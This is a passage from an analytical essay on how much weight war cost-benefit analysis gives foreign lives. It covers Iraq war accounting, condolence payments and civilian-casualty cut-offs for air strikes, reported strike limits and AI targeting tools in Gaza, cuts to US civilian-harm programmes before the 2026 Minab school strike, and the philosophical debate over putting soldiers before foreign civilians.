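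There is little real evidence on what people would pay. One estimate based on American foreign aid gives a foreign life one eighth the weight of an American life. Dana thinks aid understates what Americans would pay, because governments don't spend exactly as voters would like and because people hold back when they expect others not to contribute. Private gifts and remittances to developing countries came to $95.2 billion in 2005. Dana's own internet surveys, which asked about deaths from climate change, found that Americans valued foreign and American lives about equally, with a slight preference for Americans. Dana accepts that people might not pay what such answers suggest.

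The trouble with this method is that a person's price depends on how much sympathy Americans feel for them. Dana concedes that it would be disturbing if Americans would pay much more for white Europeans than for black Africans. War probably makes this worse, since people may feel least generous towards the civilians their own army is bombing. Giving also measures willingness to rescue people, which can differ from willingness to avoid killing them. Someone who gives nothing to save a stranger from famine may still think the army should spend a great deal to avoid killing that stranger.

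Applying the home VSL to everyone weights all deaths equally. American agencies already use one average figure for rich and poor citizens, and this extends the practice to foreigners. An economist would object that nobody's willingness to pay supports the number. Iraqis could not pay that much, Americans may not want to pay it to save Iraqis, and Iraqis might well prefer $11.8 million in cash to one fewer expected death. This objection concerns the size of the figure rather than the equal weighting, since an analyst could value every death, including American deaths, at $0.83 million and the weights would still be equal. The size matters only when the analyst has to weigh lives against money.

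### Masur's reply

Rowell and Wexler want the US government to set consistent values for foreign lives and to be open about them. Masur, in *The Intractable Normative Complexities of Valuing Foreign Lives*, doubts that any single figure could work, even for a government that cared equally about everyone. Masur imagines such a government regulating greenhouse gases. It can do little alone, so the best rule is whichever one gets China and India to act too. That might mean behaving as if Chinese and Indian lives were worth nothing, so that those countries have to protect their own people, or valuing those lives equally as a sign of good faith.

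This is a good argument about negotiating tactics, but it doesn't show that the lives have no stable weight. A government that pretended to be indifferent to get a treaty would still judge the treaty by how many people it saved, including Indians.

Masur's examples from war are harder to answer. A government might give different weights to the deaths of civilians and combatants, allies and enemies, or its own supporters and its opponents' supporters. It might also weight deaths differently in offensive and defensive wars. Some of these differences can be counted elsewhere in the calculation. Whether a war is defensive, for example, affects what a country gains by winning it, but need not change the weight given to a child's death. Giving less weight to civilians who sympathise with the enemy is a moral claim that needs its own justification. Masur concludes that governments will have to decide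 case by case, but officials who do so may give similar deaths very different weights without noticing.

Openness also has drawbacks. If a government published its figure only when the figure was high, other countries would assume that an unpublished figure was low, so partial secrecy would soon fail. Masur nevertheless agrees with Rowell and Wexler that the government should stop using numbers without giving reasons for them.

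### Payments to the bereaved

The US military has paid money after foreign deaths. In Iraq and Afghanistan, commanders could make condolence payments, usually of up to $2,500, when American forces killed a civilian. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, described these payments in 2007 as expressions of sympathy that admit no legal fault, so the amounts should not be read as prices for lives. In its example, if American forces hit a car and killed two members of a family, the family could receive up to $7,500, with $2,500 for each person and $2,500 for the car.

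An American soldier's family received far more. Bilmes and Stiglitz (2006), in *The Economic Costs of the Iraq War*, count $500,000 per death, a $100,000 death gratuity plus $400,000 of life insurance. They contrast this with the roughly $6 million per life that other parts of the government used when setting safety and environmental rules.

Neither payment measures the value of a life. Congress raised the death gratuity about eightfold during the war, from about $12,000, but this did not mean that soldiers' lives had become eight times more valuable. The gratuity helps a family that has lost an income, the insurance pays out on a policy, and a condolence payment consoles a family and may calm a neighbourhood. If $2,500 were the price of an Iraqi civilian, an Iraqi would be worth the same as a car, and a commander should have been willing to kill one to save $3,000 worth of fuel. American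 commanders worked under rules that plainly placed a higher value on civilians than that.

The gap of 200 to 1 shows how differently the two deaths affected the Pentagon's budget. Part of it reflects incomes, which were about 14 times higher in the United States than in Iraq in 2021, but that leaves another factor of 14. Part of the rest reflects what an employer owes its employees. Even so, paying $2,500 for each of the 134,000 civilians in the Costs of War count, including the many whom insurgents and militias killed, would have cost $335 million, the same as death benefits for 670 American soldiers. An official who looked only at these payments would have seen almost no financial reason to prevent civilian deaths.

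### Iraqi deaths in studies of the war

Bilmes and Stiglitz state that their total leaves out Iraqi deaths. They estimate that the war would cost the United States between $1 trillion and $2 trillion. The deaths of about 2,000 American soldiers by then, valued at $6 million each, add $12 billion, about one per cent of the lower figure. They think counting Iraq's losses, in lives and property, could raise the cost "perhaps by an order of magnitude".

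Deaths alone would not have multiplied the war's cost by ten. Bilmes and Stiglitz mention estimates of more than 30,000 and even 100,000 Iraqi dead. At the same $6 million each, those tolls would add $180 billion and $600 billion. Raising the total from $1 trillion to $10 trillion would take another 1.5 million deaths, or enormous damage to property. Equal weighting adds considerably to their estimate of the war's cost, but much less than they suggest.

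In a study published in 2005, Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec listed Iraq's costs separately. The blog iSteve (2005), in *Dept. of Now They Tell Us*, quotes their expected costs through 2015, which were $604 billion for the United States, $95 billion for its coalition partners and $306 billion for Iraq. They compared this worldwide total of about $1 trillion with $429 billion in costs that the war would avoid. A study can include Iraq's costs without giving Iraqi lives equal weight. At $6 million a death, $306 billion would cover 51,000 deaths, even if Iraq had suffered no other damage. The Costs of War project had counted well over twice as many civilian deaths by 2013.

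Raising Hausken's stated weight from one tenth to 1 increases the value of Iraqi losses (200,000 killed and a million injured) from $270 billion to $2.7 trillion. It also raises the value of the harm the war supposedly averted, 50,000 deaths and 250,000 injuries under Saddam Hussein, from $68 billion to $675 billion. The net human loss grows from $380 billion to $2.2 trillion.

With three equal multipliers, the result of Hausken's formula falls from +0.873 to about +0.27, which still favors the war. An Iraqi life would have to count for 1.4 American ones before the deaths outweighed the assumed $3 trillion of other gains. But the result now goes against the war once the multiplier on human value exceeds about 0.4, instead of 0.8. Someone who cares moderately more about lives than about money and influence would therefore switch from supporting the war to opposing it.

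### The American account with Iraqis in it

The effect of the weight is easiest to see when we count only deaths. Kniesner and colleagues count 4,398 American service members who died in Iraq. At $11.8 million each, their deaths come to about $52 billion. The table adds Iraqi civilian deaths at four different dollar values.

| Price of an Iraqi death | Weight | Cost of 100,000 deaths | Cost of 134,000 deaths |
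|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| Scaled by income, $0.83 million | 0.07 | $83 billion | $112 billion |
| Implied by US foreign aid, $1.48 million | 0.125 | $148 billion | $198 billion |
| American VSL, $11.8 million | 1 | $1.18 trillion | $1.58 trillion |

Even at the income-scaled price, Iraqi civilian deaths cost twice as much in total as American military deaths. Refining the American figure matters far less, since replacing $11.8 million per death with $5.8 million, the average when the VSL follows soldiers' pay, takes only $26 billion off the American total.

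At equal weights, errors in the death count also change the total by large amounts. The Costs of War project thought a complete count might double its 134,000, which would add another $1.58 trillion. Truthdig's *The Costs of War* reports a minimum of 123,000 civilians from the same project. The difference of 11,000 deaths between these two minimums is worth $130 billion at the American VSL, two and a half times the value of all the American military deaths.

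Truthdig reports at least 189,000 dead in all, including soldiers and fighters on every side as well as civilians. Weighting all these deaths equally brings the total to $2.2 trillion. Excluding insurgents because they chose to fight, as some people would, means no longer weighting every death equally.

An account of the decision to invade should include people whom insurgents and militias killed, if those people would have lived without the war. Who killed them matters for blame and compensation, but it doesn't change how many deaths resulted from the decision.

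### Lives that a war might save

Equal weighting increases the benefits counted for a war as well as the harms, which can favour intervention. Suppose only the value of human life counts and, as in Hausken's illustration, Hussein's government would have injured five Iraqis for every one it killed. With a weight of one tenth on Iraqis, the war breaks even if it prevents about 333,000 Iraqi deaths. With equal weights, it breaks even at about 213,000. Equal weighting increases Iraqi losses and gains in the same proportion but leaves American losses unchanged, so fewer prevented Iraqi deaths are needed to offset them.

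In *War in Iraq versus Containment* (2006), Steven Davis, Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel compared the war with containing Hussein, based on what a well-informed person could have expected in early 2003. They estimated that war would cost the United States between $100 billion and $870 billion. Containment would cost nearly $300 billion, or as much as $700 billion after allowing for several security risks. They also judged that more Iraqis would probably die under containment than in a war that removed Hussein.

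If that forecast was right, someone who counted Iraqis equally had more reason to support the invasion than someone who ignored them. With the war at its highest estimate, $870 billion, containment at its lowest, $300 billion, and each life valued at $6 million, the war would be the better choice if containment killed 95,000 more Iraqis than the war would. If Iraqi lives had a weight of 0.07, the difference would have to be about 1.35 million deaths, and at a weight of zero, no number of Iraqi deaths would make the war the better choice.

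The forecast now looks poor. Hausken cites a survey of Iraqi mortality that found the risk of death was 2.5 times higher in the 17.8 months after the invasion than in the 14.6 months before it. That survey covers only the start of the war, and nobody can observe how many people a surviving Hussein government would have killed by 2013. But the war would have had to prevent a great many deaths to offset a six-figure civilian toll. Someone who expected the war to save 50,000 Iraqi lives, when it actually took 50,000, would have misjudged its value by $600 billion if Iraqi lives get equal weight and by nothing if they get zero weight. Accurate forecasts of foreign deaths therefore matter much more when foreign lives count fully.

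The comparison also depends on which alternatives the analyst includes. If sanctions caused many of the deaths under containment, loosening the sanctions might have saved more Iraqis than either war or containment. An analyst who gives Iraqi lives no weight has no reason to look for that option on their behalf.

*Cost-Benefit Analysis of Discretionary Wars* covers five other American wars (Korea, Vietnam, Grenada, Panama and the First Gulf War). Ratner (2019), in *Discretionary Wars, Cost-Benefit Analysis, and the Rashomon Effect*, notes that costs exceeded benefits in all five. The benefits include influence for the United States. Yet in Korea and the Gulf, American forces defended a country that its neighbour had invaded. A worldwide account would include whatever South Koreans and Kuwaitis gained, as well as the deaths on all sides, so its result could be better or worse than the American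 one.

In a humanitarian intervention, foreigners receive most of the benefit, so the weight given to their lives can determine whether the intervention is worth its cost. Dana mentions an estimate that Congress had appropriated $8.83 billion for operations in Kosovo by 2003, and presumes that concern about ethnic killing was a large part of the reason. If foreign lives count the same as American lives, at $11.8 million each, preventing about 750 deaths would justify that sum. If they count one eighth as much, the number rises to about 6,000. If they count for nothing, the spending would have to be justified by some other benefit to Americans, such as a more stable Europe.

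Now take an invented rescue in which 100 soldiers and 500 foreign civilians die and 5,000 other civilians survive a massacre. With a weight of *w* on each foreign civilian, the rescue is worthwhile on lives alone if

5,000*w* > 100 + 500*w*, so *w* > 0.022.

Every positive weight in the Iraq table passes this test, but rescues can fail. If the 600 people die whether or not the mission succeeds, the mission needs a 39 per cent chance of success to be worthwhile at a weight of 0.07, and a 12 per cent chance at equal weights. A government that counted foreigners equally would therefore accept missions that would probably fail, and would rely on the kind of forecast that went wrong in Iraq.

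It would also have to consider what else the money could do. Suppose the rescue costs $9 billion, or $2 million for each of the 4,500 foreign lives it saves on balance, and that vaccines could save children elsewhere for $10,000 each. Spent on vaccines, the $9 billion would save 900,000 children. Under equal weighting, the vaccines are therefore the better choice unless the government has money for both, though the rescue is still far better than doing nothing.

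## Limits on expected civilian deaths in air strikes

During a war, officers may have to decide on hundreds of air strikes a day, too many to do a cost-benefit study of each one. Instead, analysts estimate how many civilians a strike would kill or injure. Under standing rules, that estimate determines who may approve the strike.

### Estimating the casualties

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) divides the American procedure into five levels and requires commanders to apply it when they judge proportionality. According to military lawyers writing for Just Security, analysts first work out how far from the aim point a weapon could do harm, and check whether any civilians or protected buildings are within that distance. If so, they look for ways to remove the danger, such as a more accurate weapon or a different direction of attack.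 They estimate casualties only if civilians would still be at risk after these changes.

Planners base that figure on tables that list how many people usually occupy a type of building at a given hour and what share of them a type of weapon is likely to hurt. Suppose the tables list 40 people for a block of flats at night and 16 by day, and the weapon would hurt half of them. The estimate is 20 casualties at night and 8 by day, so the planners have a reason to wait until morning. If a drone crew has watched the block and counted six people, the planners use that count instead of the occupancy figure from the table.

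The tables can be badly out of date. Marc Garlasco, who chose targets for the Pentagon in 2003 and later investigated air strikes for the United Nations, told the trade newspaper Defense Daily that the planners of the Iraq invasion had used old census figures. He also said that the military almost never compared its estimates with the number of people who died. A Pentagon spokesman replied that statistics on a single estimating tool were impractical because too many things affect civilian casualties. Larry Lewis, who co-wrote a study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, strongly disagreed, because predicted and actual harm were known to differ.

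Underestimating civilian deaths has the same effect on a decision as giving civilians a lower weight. If analysts expect 2 civilian deaths from strikes that kill 20, a planner who gives civilians a weight of 1 will make the same choice as a planner who knows the true number but gives them a weight of 0.1.

In March 2017 an American aircraft bombed a building in Mosul, Iraq, to kill two snipers on its second floor. The bomb set off explosives that Islamic State had planted there, and more than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had kept drones from filming the building for the previous two days. The general who approved the strike did not know the civilians were inside, so the value the general placed on civilian lives could not protect them. The officer who investigated concluded that knowing about them would have led the general to refuse the strike.

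### Who may approve a strike

The casualty cut-off, which the American military called the non-combatant cut-off value (NCV), determines how senior an officer must be to approve a strike, based on the estimated harm to civilians. In Just Security's example, a strike expected to harm two civilians needs approval from a one-star general, while a lower-ranking team could approve one expected to harm nobody. A former senior military lawyer quoted in BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* said the cut-off determines who can approve an attack, not whether it may go ahead. A strike above the cut-off can still be lawful, and one below it can be unlawful if the target is trivial.

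Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force colonel, told Defense Daily that the American military began setting such limits so that commanders could strike more freely. On the first day of the war in Afghanistan, in October 2001, a drone crew found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. A lawyer at headquarters in Florida forbade a strike because the four people around Omar might have been civilians. Gersten, who ran the drone cell, was sure they were bodyguards. Omar drove away, and the Americans never caught him. Some months later US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East and Afghanistan, held a conference to agree on limits in advance. If the limit was six, a general could order a strike on a target with four bystanders without persuading a lawyer first.

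Most cut-offs are classified, but some have become public.

| Campaign | Cut-off | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003 | 30 | Documents published by WikiLeaks, and Defense Daily |
| Iraq, after 2010 | 6 | Press reports |
| Afghanistan, during the troop surge | As low as 1 | BuzzFeed News |
| Islamic State, March 2015 | 0 | A declassified Pentagon investigation |
| Islamic State in Iraq, about 2016 | 5 | Anonymous officials |

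Each figure covers only part of a war. Within the same country, the cut-off could differ between special forces and ordinary air crews, and from one target to another. Gersten said it was 30 expected civilian deaths for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander. At the end of 2016, commanders again relaxed the rules for strikes against Islamic State.

A cut-off of zero also did not prevent civilian deaths. The 2015 figure is public because the Pentagon investigated a strike on a checkpoint at Hatra, in Iraq, that probably killed four civilians, including a child. Officers could also request a higher limit. During the campaign against Islamic State, Gersten sometimes woke General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to request a limit of 15, and said that Austin agreed "100 times out of 100". Gersten may have asked only when the case was strong. But if a superior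 always says yes, the cut-off only adds a phone call and some delay, and an official limit of zero is poor evidence of how much the military valued civilian lives.

### The removal of the cut-off

The Pentagon removed civilian casualty cut-offs from its doctrine in 2018. Its spokesman told Defense Daily that "we did not find them to be either effective or useful". But Just Security's lawyers wrote afterwards that, under the rules of engagement, the authority to approve a strike still depended on a tolerated level of civilian casualties.

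Supporters of removing the limits think a fixed number interferes with a commander's judgment and helps the enemy. A former senior military official told BuzzFeed News that once militants hear that the Americans won't strike when civilians are present, they never travel without a woman in the front seat and a child in the back. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, argued that a limit of zero expected civilian deaths went far beyond what the law requires and prolonged the war, giving Islamic State more time to commit atrocities.

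Someone who weights all civilian deaths equally should take Deptula's argument seriously, but whether it holds depends on numbers that Deptula did not give. Suppose that under a loose rule a siege lasts six months and air strikes kill 60 civilians a month, or 360 in all. Under a strict rule the siege lasts seven months and air strikes kill 10 civilians a month, or 70 in all. The strikes kill 290 fewer civilians under the strict rule, so it leads to more deaths overall only if the enemy and the ground fighting kill more than 290 people in the extra month.

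Critics of removing the cut-off wanted something that would make commanders think about civilians they never see. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch said that without a cut-off or something like it, nobody has to discuss how many deaths are acceptable. Chris Woods, the director of Airwars, which tracks civilian deaths, said there was strong evidence that civilians fare better when the cut-off is lower. That pattern may partly reflect the kind of fighting, since a force can more easily keep to a cut-off of 1 when it is chasing individual insurgents than when it is retaking a city.

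Garlasco took a middle position, arguing that the cut-off had served little purpose because nobody could trust the estimates behind it. He preferred a wider system in which the military trains for civilian protection, tracks the harm it does, investigates it and makes amends. Woods would have worried less about losing the cut-off if such checks had existed. Bad estimates are a weak reason to drop the cut-off without also improving the estimates, because a commander who judges each strike individually has to rely on the same figures.

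### The weight behind a cut-off

An observer who knows the cut-off for a strike and how much the target matters can work out an implied weight for the lives of the people who may die, even though the cut-off doesn't specify one. Suppose a colonel may approve strikes expected to kill up to 10 civilians, or 30 if the target is a regional commander. The force's analysts forecast how many of its own soldiers each target would kill if left alone. Suppose also that the strikes are certain to succeed and are the only way to stop the target.

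| Target | Own soldiers saved | Colonel's limit | Break-even weight at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortar team | 2 | 10 | 0.2 |
| Bomb-maker | 5 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Regional commander | 12 | 30 | 0.4 |

If striking the mortar team kills 10 civilians, each given a weight of *w*, the strike saves lives on balance only if 10*w* < 2. A colonel who approves it is acting as if *w* were 0.2 or less. For the bomb-maker, the same limit of 10 implies a weight of 0.5, so a single limit for all targets doesn't correspond to a single weight. To apply a weight of 0.2 to all three targets, the force would have to set limits of 10, 25 and 60. With equal weighting, the limits would be 2, 5 and 12.

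The whole force's limit can also be higher than the colonel's. If a general regularly approves strikes expected to kill 25 civilians when the target is a mortar team, the force's implied weight is at most 0.08, however strict the colonel's rules are.

These results depend on the forecast. If the strike on the mortar team has only an even chance of success, it saves one soldier on average, and the break-even weight falls to 0.1. If the bomb-maker would also have killed four local civilians, the condition becomes 10*w* < 5 + 4*w*, and the break-even weight rises to 0.83. If the bomb-maker would have killed 10 or more local civilians, the strike saves lives on balance at any positive weight, so an observer can't infer anything about the weight from the colonel's approval.

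Armed forces don't publish such forecasts. Gersten's figures of 30 for bin Laden and zero for a low-level commander show that American officials thought bin Laden a far more important target, but without the forecasts we can't tell how much weight they gave to bystanders' lives.

Many military lawyers dislike this kind of arithmetic. Geoffrey Corn, a former military lawyer, told BuzzFeed News that neither law nor doctrine contains a table in which a tank is worth two civilian casualties and a command post five. Gersten complained that a number fixed in advance can't allow for the confusion and timing of a fight. Corn is right about the law, and a court could not convict or acquit a colonel by calculating an implied weight. But the calculation is useful for checking consistency. A colonel who accepts 10 deaths to destroy one mortar team but refuses 3 to destroy another just as dangerous should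 be able to say what else was different.

### How lawyers weigh harm against advantage

*Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities* (Gillard, 2018) is the most detailed public guide to the civilian side of the proportionality test. Gillard, a lawyer, wrote it for the think tank Chatham House after meetings with military and government lawyers, humanitarian organisations and academics. Planners first identify the harm they can reasonably foresee. They then give weights to that harm and to the expected military advantage, and ask whether the harm would be excessive in comparison.

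This test assigns weight to the harm as a whole, not to individual people by nationality. Harm counts for less if it is unlikely and for more if it is severe. The weight also depends on what has already happened, so damage to a water treatment plant counts for more if earlier attacks have disabled the other plants. Displacing people doesn't count as harm under the rule, but Gillard thinks it should affect the weight given to destroyed buildings, so a home should count for more than a shop.

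Military advantage and civilian harm have no natural unit in common. In the invented example, the analysts could compare them because the only advantage was a number of soldiers saved. A real strike might cut a supply road or disrupt an enemy's command for a week, and the number of deaths this prevents, if any, may depend on the rest of the campaign. Even a perfect forecast would not settle the comparison, because a state may value holding a town for reasons other than the lives it saves. Gillard calls military advantage and civilian harm incommensurable but doesn't think this makes the judgment impossible. Judges in human rights cases weigh privacy against national security, which also have no common unit.

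"Excessive" is the only standard in the treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross had proposed a ban on attacks that were not "proportionate", but some states objected to that word. Gillard finds no sign that the imbalance must be large before an attack breaks the rule, although under the statute of the International Criminal Court an attack is a war crime only if the expected harm is "clearly excessive". Courts ask what a reasonable commander would have expected with the information available at the time, so an attack can be lawful even if it kills far more civilians than expected.

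Extreme cases are easy to judge. Bombing a lone fuel tanker in the middle of a crowded city is excessive, while an ammunition depot can be bombed even if there is a farmer in the field next to it. Courts have given little guidance on the cases in between. In 2010 a German prosecutor considered a NATO air strike in Afghanistan on two fuel tankers that the Taliban had stolen, with a high-level regional commander among the people nearby. The prosecutor thought that killing several dozen civilians would not have been disproportionate. In another case, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia considered the shelling of a football match attended by about 200 people, between a fifth and a half of them soldiers. The judges found that excessive civilian harm was clearly foreseeable, but Gillard points out that they didn't need to weigh the harm at all, because the attackers apparently didn't know that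 any soldiers were there.

The same tribunal's appeal judges overturned a ruling that it was excessive to fire twelve shells at the apartment of Milan Martić, the Croatian Serb leader. They objected that the trial judges had not concretely assessed the military advantage or made findings about the resulting casualties. This suggests that a court needs some numbers, though numbers alone can't decide the case.

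A casualty estimate supplies one of those numbers. Gillard describes such methods as a way to make commanders' decisions better informed and more consistent, but the final step is still a value judgment that no formula can replace. Low cut-offs are also weak evidence of what states think the law requires, because some are stricter than the law. NATO allowed no expected civilian casualties in its Libya campaign, and a 2010 order in Afghanistan required commanders to establish that no civilians were present before they approved an air strike.

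Just Security's lawyers think that in practice the duty to take precautions protects civilians more than proportionality does. Planners can often meet that duty without comparing deaths with military advantage.

### The limits reported in Gaza

Much higher limits than the American ones have been reported in Israel's war in Gaza, mainly by anonymous sources. For *'Lavender'*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call, Yuval Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said that in the war's first weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on one junior Hamas fighter, and that it had several times allowed more than 100 in a strike on a battalion or brigade commander.

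Abraham's sources described two systems that used artificial intelligence to suggest targets. Lavender rated people by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At one stage it had marked as many as 37,000 people. The Gospel suggested buildings. According to the sources, the army knew that Lavender was wrong in about one case in ten, and an officer might spend 20 seconds on a name, mainly to check that it belonged to a man. They also said that software estimated how many people were in a house from the number who lived there before the war. If the army thought half of a neighbourhood had fled, the software counted five people in a house that normally held ten, whether or not the people who lived there had left.

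The Israeli military denied much of this. It said it does not use artificial intelligence to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it may attack. It also said its analysts examine each target individually and its officers assess the expected advantage and civilian harm of each strike. It has acknowledged using the Gospel to produce targets quickly, with people reviewing the suggestions.

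A second investigation supports the reported limit for junior fighters. *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* (New York Times, 2024) describes an order of 7 October 2023 that let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian deaths in a strike. The newspaper's reporters interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials and were told that the limit in earlier wars was often zero, sometimes five and only rarely ten or more. The Israeli military acknowledged that its rules had changed after the Hamas attack that day, but said that its methods remained lawful. It tightened the limits again from November. The figure of 20 is therefore fairly well supported, while the claims about how officers used Lavender depend more heavily on Abraham's six sources.

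If every life counts the same, a strike at the limit of 20 civilian deaths would save lives on balance only if killing one junior fighter prevented more than 20 other deaths. If one target in ten was not a fighter, killing each real fighter would have to prevent more than 22. If killing a fighter saved only one Israeli soldier, approving the strike would imply that a Palestinian civilian's life counted at most 0.05 times as much as the soldier's. These figures apply only to strikes at the limit, and many strikes will have endangered fewer people. Israeli planners may also have counted the defeat of Hamas as an advantage that can't be measured in lives.

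### American policy since 2025

The American military had built something like Garlasco's wider system by early 2025. Its August 2022 plan contained 133 actions, including a new centre for civilian protection and staff in each regional command. A department-wide policy followed in December 2023. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, judged that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the plan's eleven objectives and partly completed the other four.

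That month two senior officials proposed major changes to the programme. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but the department had already stopped paying for a database of civilian harm and had lost or reassigned many of the programme's staff. The inspector general warned that the department may no longer comply with a policy that federal law requires. The under secretary responsible rejected the recommendation to draw up a plan for complying.

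According to ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed*, Hegseth asked the heads of the major commands to choose between cutting the civilian protection programme's staff by 65 per cent, keeping only a small office in Washington, and ending the programme. Nine chose the first option, and two asked to keep everything. Central Command wanted to keep all 16 of its specialists and warned that cuts would raise the risk of hitting the wrong targets and make its operations less efficient. The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War*, citing The Intercept, reported that Central Command had one specialist left and that the protection centre had shrunk from 40 people to nine.

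The commanders' answers matter for the question of weights because even an official who gave foreign civilians a weight of zero would have had a reason to keep the specialists if they helped pilots avoid wasting bombs on the wrong buildings.

The first large campaign after the cuts began targeted the Houthi movement in Yemen in spring 2025. The Pentagon's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* attributes 153 deaths and 243 injuries to three strikes.

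| Date in 2025 | Place | Civilians killed | Civilians injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 April | Sanaa | 5 | 25 |
| 17 April | Ras Isa port | 80 | 171 |
| 28 April | Near Saada | 68 | 47 |

The department decided against condolence payments in all three cases. For comparison, CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) gives official totals of nearly 500 deaths in 2017, one in 2023 and two in 2024.

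The true toll in Yemen is probably higher than 153, because Central Command was still assessing 15 other incidents there when it drew up the figures. The Yemeni group Mwatana for Human Rights investigated 46 incidents between December 2023 and May 2025 and counted at least 213 civilians killed (*Deaths and Human Costs of U.S. Airstrikes on Civilian Populations in Yemen*, 2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that 208 of those deaths came after President Trump returned to office. The official total also depends on who is classed as a civilian. For 2025, it includes nobody killed in American strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, where the department found no civilian casualties. When a government classes people as combatants, it leaves them out of its civilian death toll and out of the estimates of civilian deaths that it checks against its cut-offs.

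In June 2025 American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites, and Central Command assessed that no civilians died. On the first day of the far larger war that began on 28 February 2026, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. By late September the Pentagon had not released its investigation, but officials involved in it gave the Los Angeles Times an account for *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

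Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that officials described to Bloomberg outdated intelligence, too little time and too few people checking. The site had once belonged to a military compound, but satellite images showed nearly a decade of changes, and the school operated openly. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The officials said that no civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site, and that some staff expected Maven, a targeting system built by Palantir, to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

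If the planners believed the school was a military building, neither a cut-off nor equal weighting would have protected the children, because the estimate of civilian deaths would not have included them. Specialists who check what a building is used for, or more time, could have protected them.

Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that in September a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The finding covers the strike on the school in Minab and a strike in Lamerd that killed 22 people. A White House spokeswoman responded that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The United States had still not publicly accepted responsibility for the school strike.

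The Pentagon had also not published a civilian death toll for the Iran war. Human Rights Watch (2026) notes that American forces used more than 10,000 munitions there and expects the next annual report to show higher casualties. In May the American commander of the war dismissed reports of civilian deaths and said the military had no means of corroborating reported strikes on schools and hospitals, according to The Intercept (2026). The database that lost its funding was meant to help corroborate such reports. By August the Pentagon was considering a partial revival of the civilian-harm programme, and a spokesperson had said that the department remained committed to its responsibilities. But ProPublica's *Empty Seat* reports that in September the Pentagon sent nobody to a Brussels meeting of the international group on civilian harm that it had co-founded three years earlier.

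## Whether soldiers may be put before foreign civilians

To kill fewer civilians, an army may have to send in soldiers on foot instead of attacking from the air, and some of those soldiers may die. Philosophers and lawyers have argued fiercely about how much of this danger soldiers should accept, especially since Israel's war in Gaza in December 2008 and January 2009. McMahan (2010), in *The Just Distribution of Harm Between Combatants and Noncombatants*, reports that the war killed more than 1,000 Palestinians, most of them civilians according to most observers, and ten Israeli soldiers.

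Much of the dispute concerned two 2005 articles by Asa Kasher, a philosopher who advised the Israeli military, and Amos Yadlin, its chief of intelligence during the war. Many Israelis believed the articles had influenced the campaign. Critics of the articles thought the army's official position was closer to their own, but that its troops had not always followed it.

### The case for putting soldiers first

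Kasher and Yadlin start from the premise that a democracy's highest duty is to protect its citizens' lives. Soldiers are citizens in uniform, and in Israel often conscripts, so the duty covers them too. The state may send them into danger only for a compelling reason, such as defending the country. In *Civilians First*, Kasher takes the stricter position that the state may risk soldiers' lives only when it has no choice, so it should prefer an effective air operation to a ground operation.

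Kasher and Yadlin's next premise is that a state is responsible for everyone under its effective control, whatever their nationality. In *Human Life in the War on Terrorism* (2016), they describe effective control as established authority combined with the ability to use it. They argue that Israel had no such control over Gaza, so it was not responsible for the fact that fighters there operated among civilians, and that most of the blame for harm to those civilians belongs to the fighters.

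Bohrer and Osiel summarise the resulting ranking in *Proportionality in Military Force at War's Multiple Levels*. The state's own civilians and others under its control come first, then its soldiers, then foreign civilians outside its control. Under this ranking, the army should still warn a terrorist's neighbours and choose precise weapons, but it need not put soldiers in extra danger just to spare those neighbours.

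Kasher and Yadlin qualify this order of priority by accepting the rule of proportionality. They reject an attack if its harm to civilians would be excessive compared with its military advantage, though they count soldiers' safety as part of that advantage. Among the attacks that pass this test, they won't put soldiers in more danger to spare civilians. If both the strike and the raid in the invented case are proportionate, then on their principle the army should choose the strike, which saves 4 soldiers but kills 50 more civilians than the raid. The same would be true if the strike saved only one soldier.

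These premises don't justify putting soldiers before foreign civilians. If a soldier's life is as precious as anyone else's, as Kasher and Yadlin say, that is a reason to count it equally, not for more. McMahan calls the step from equal worth to priority a non sequitur. The premise about control also falls short, because people can have a duty to avoid harming someone even when they aren't responsible for that person being in danger. For example, a driver has to brake for a pedestrian who has chosen to walk along an unlit road.

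The state's duty to its soldiers doesn't justify putting them before foreign civilians either. McMahan imagines a mother who sends her child on a dangerous errand and, because she has a special duty to protect the child, tells the child to stay safe even if this means harming bystanders. Her instructions can't give the child a right to harm bystanders that an orphan would lack. Likewise, a state's duty to its soldiers can't give them a right to kill more foreign civilians than they would otherwise be allowed to kill. If it could, Palestinian fighters would never be allowed to put their own safety first, even in a just cause, because no state has a duty to protect them.

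Perhaps Kasher and Yadlin mean only that a state can't require its citizens to die for foreigners. McMahan replies that the state may then have to give up the attack, because a harm too great to impose on its own citizens in their own defence is certainly too great to impose on outsiders.

### The hostages at Manara

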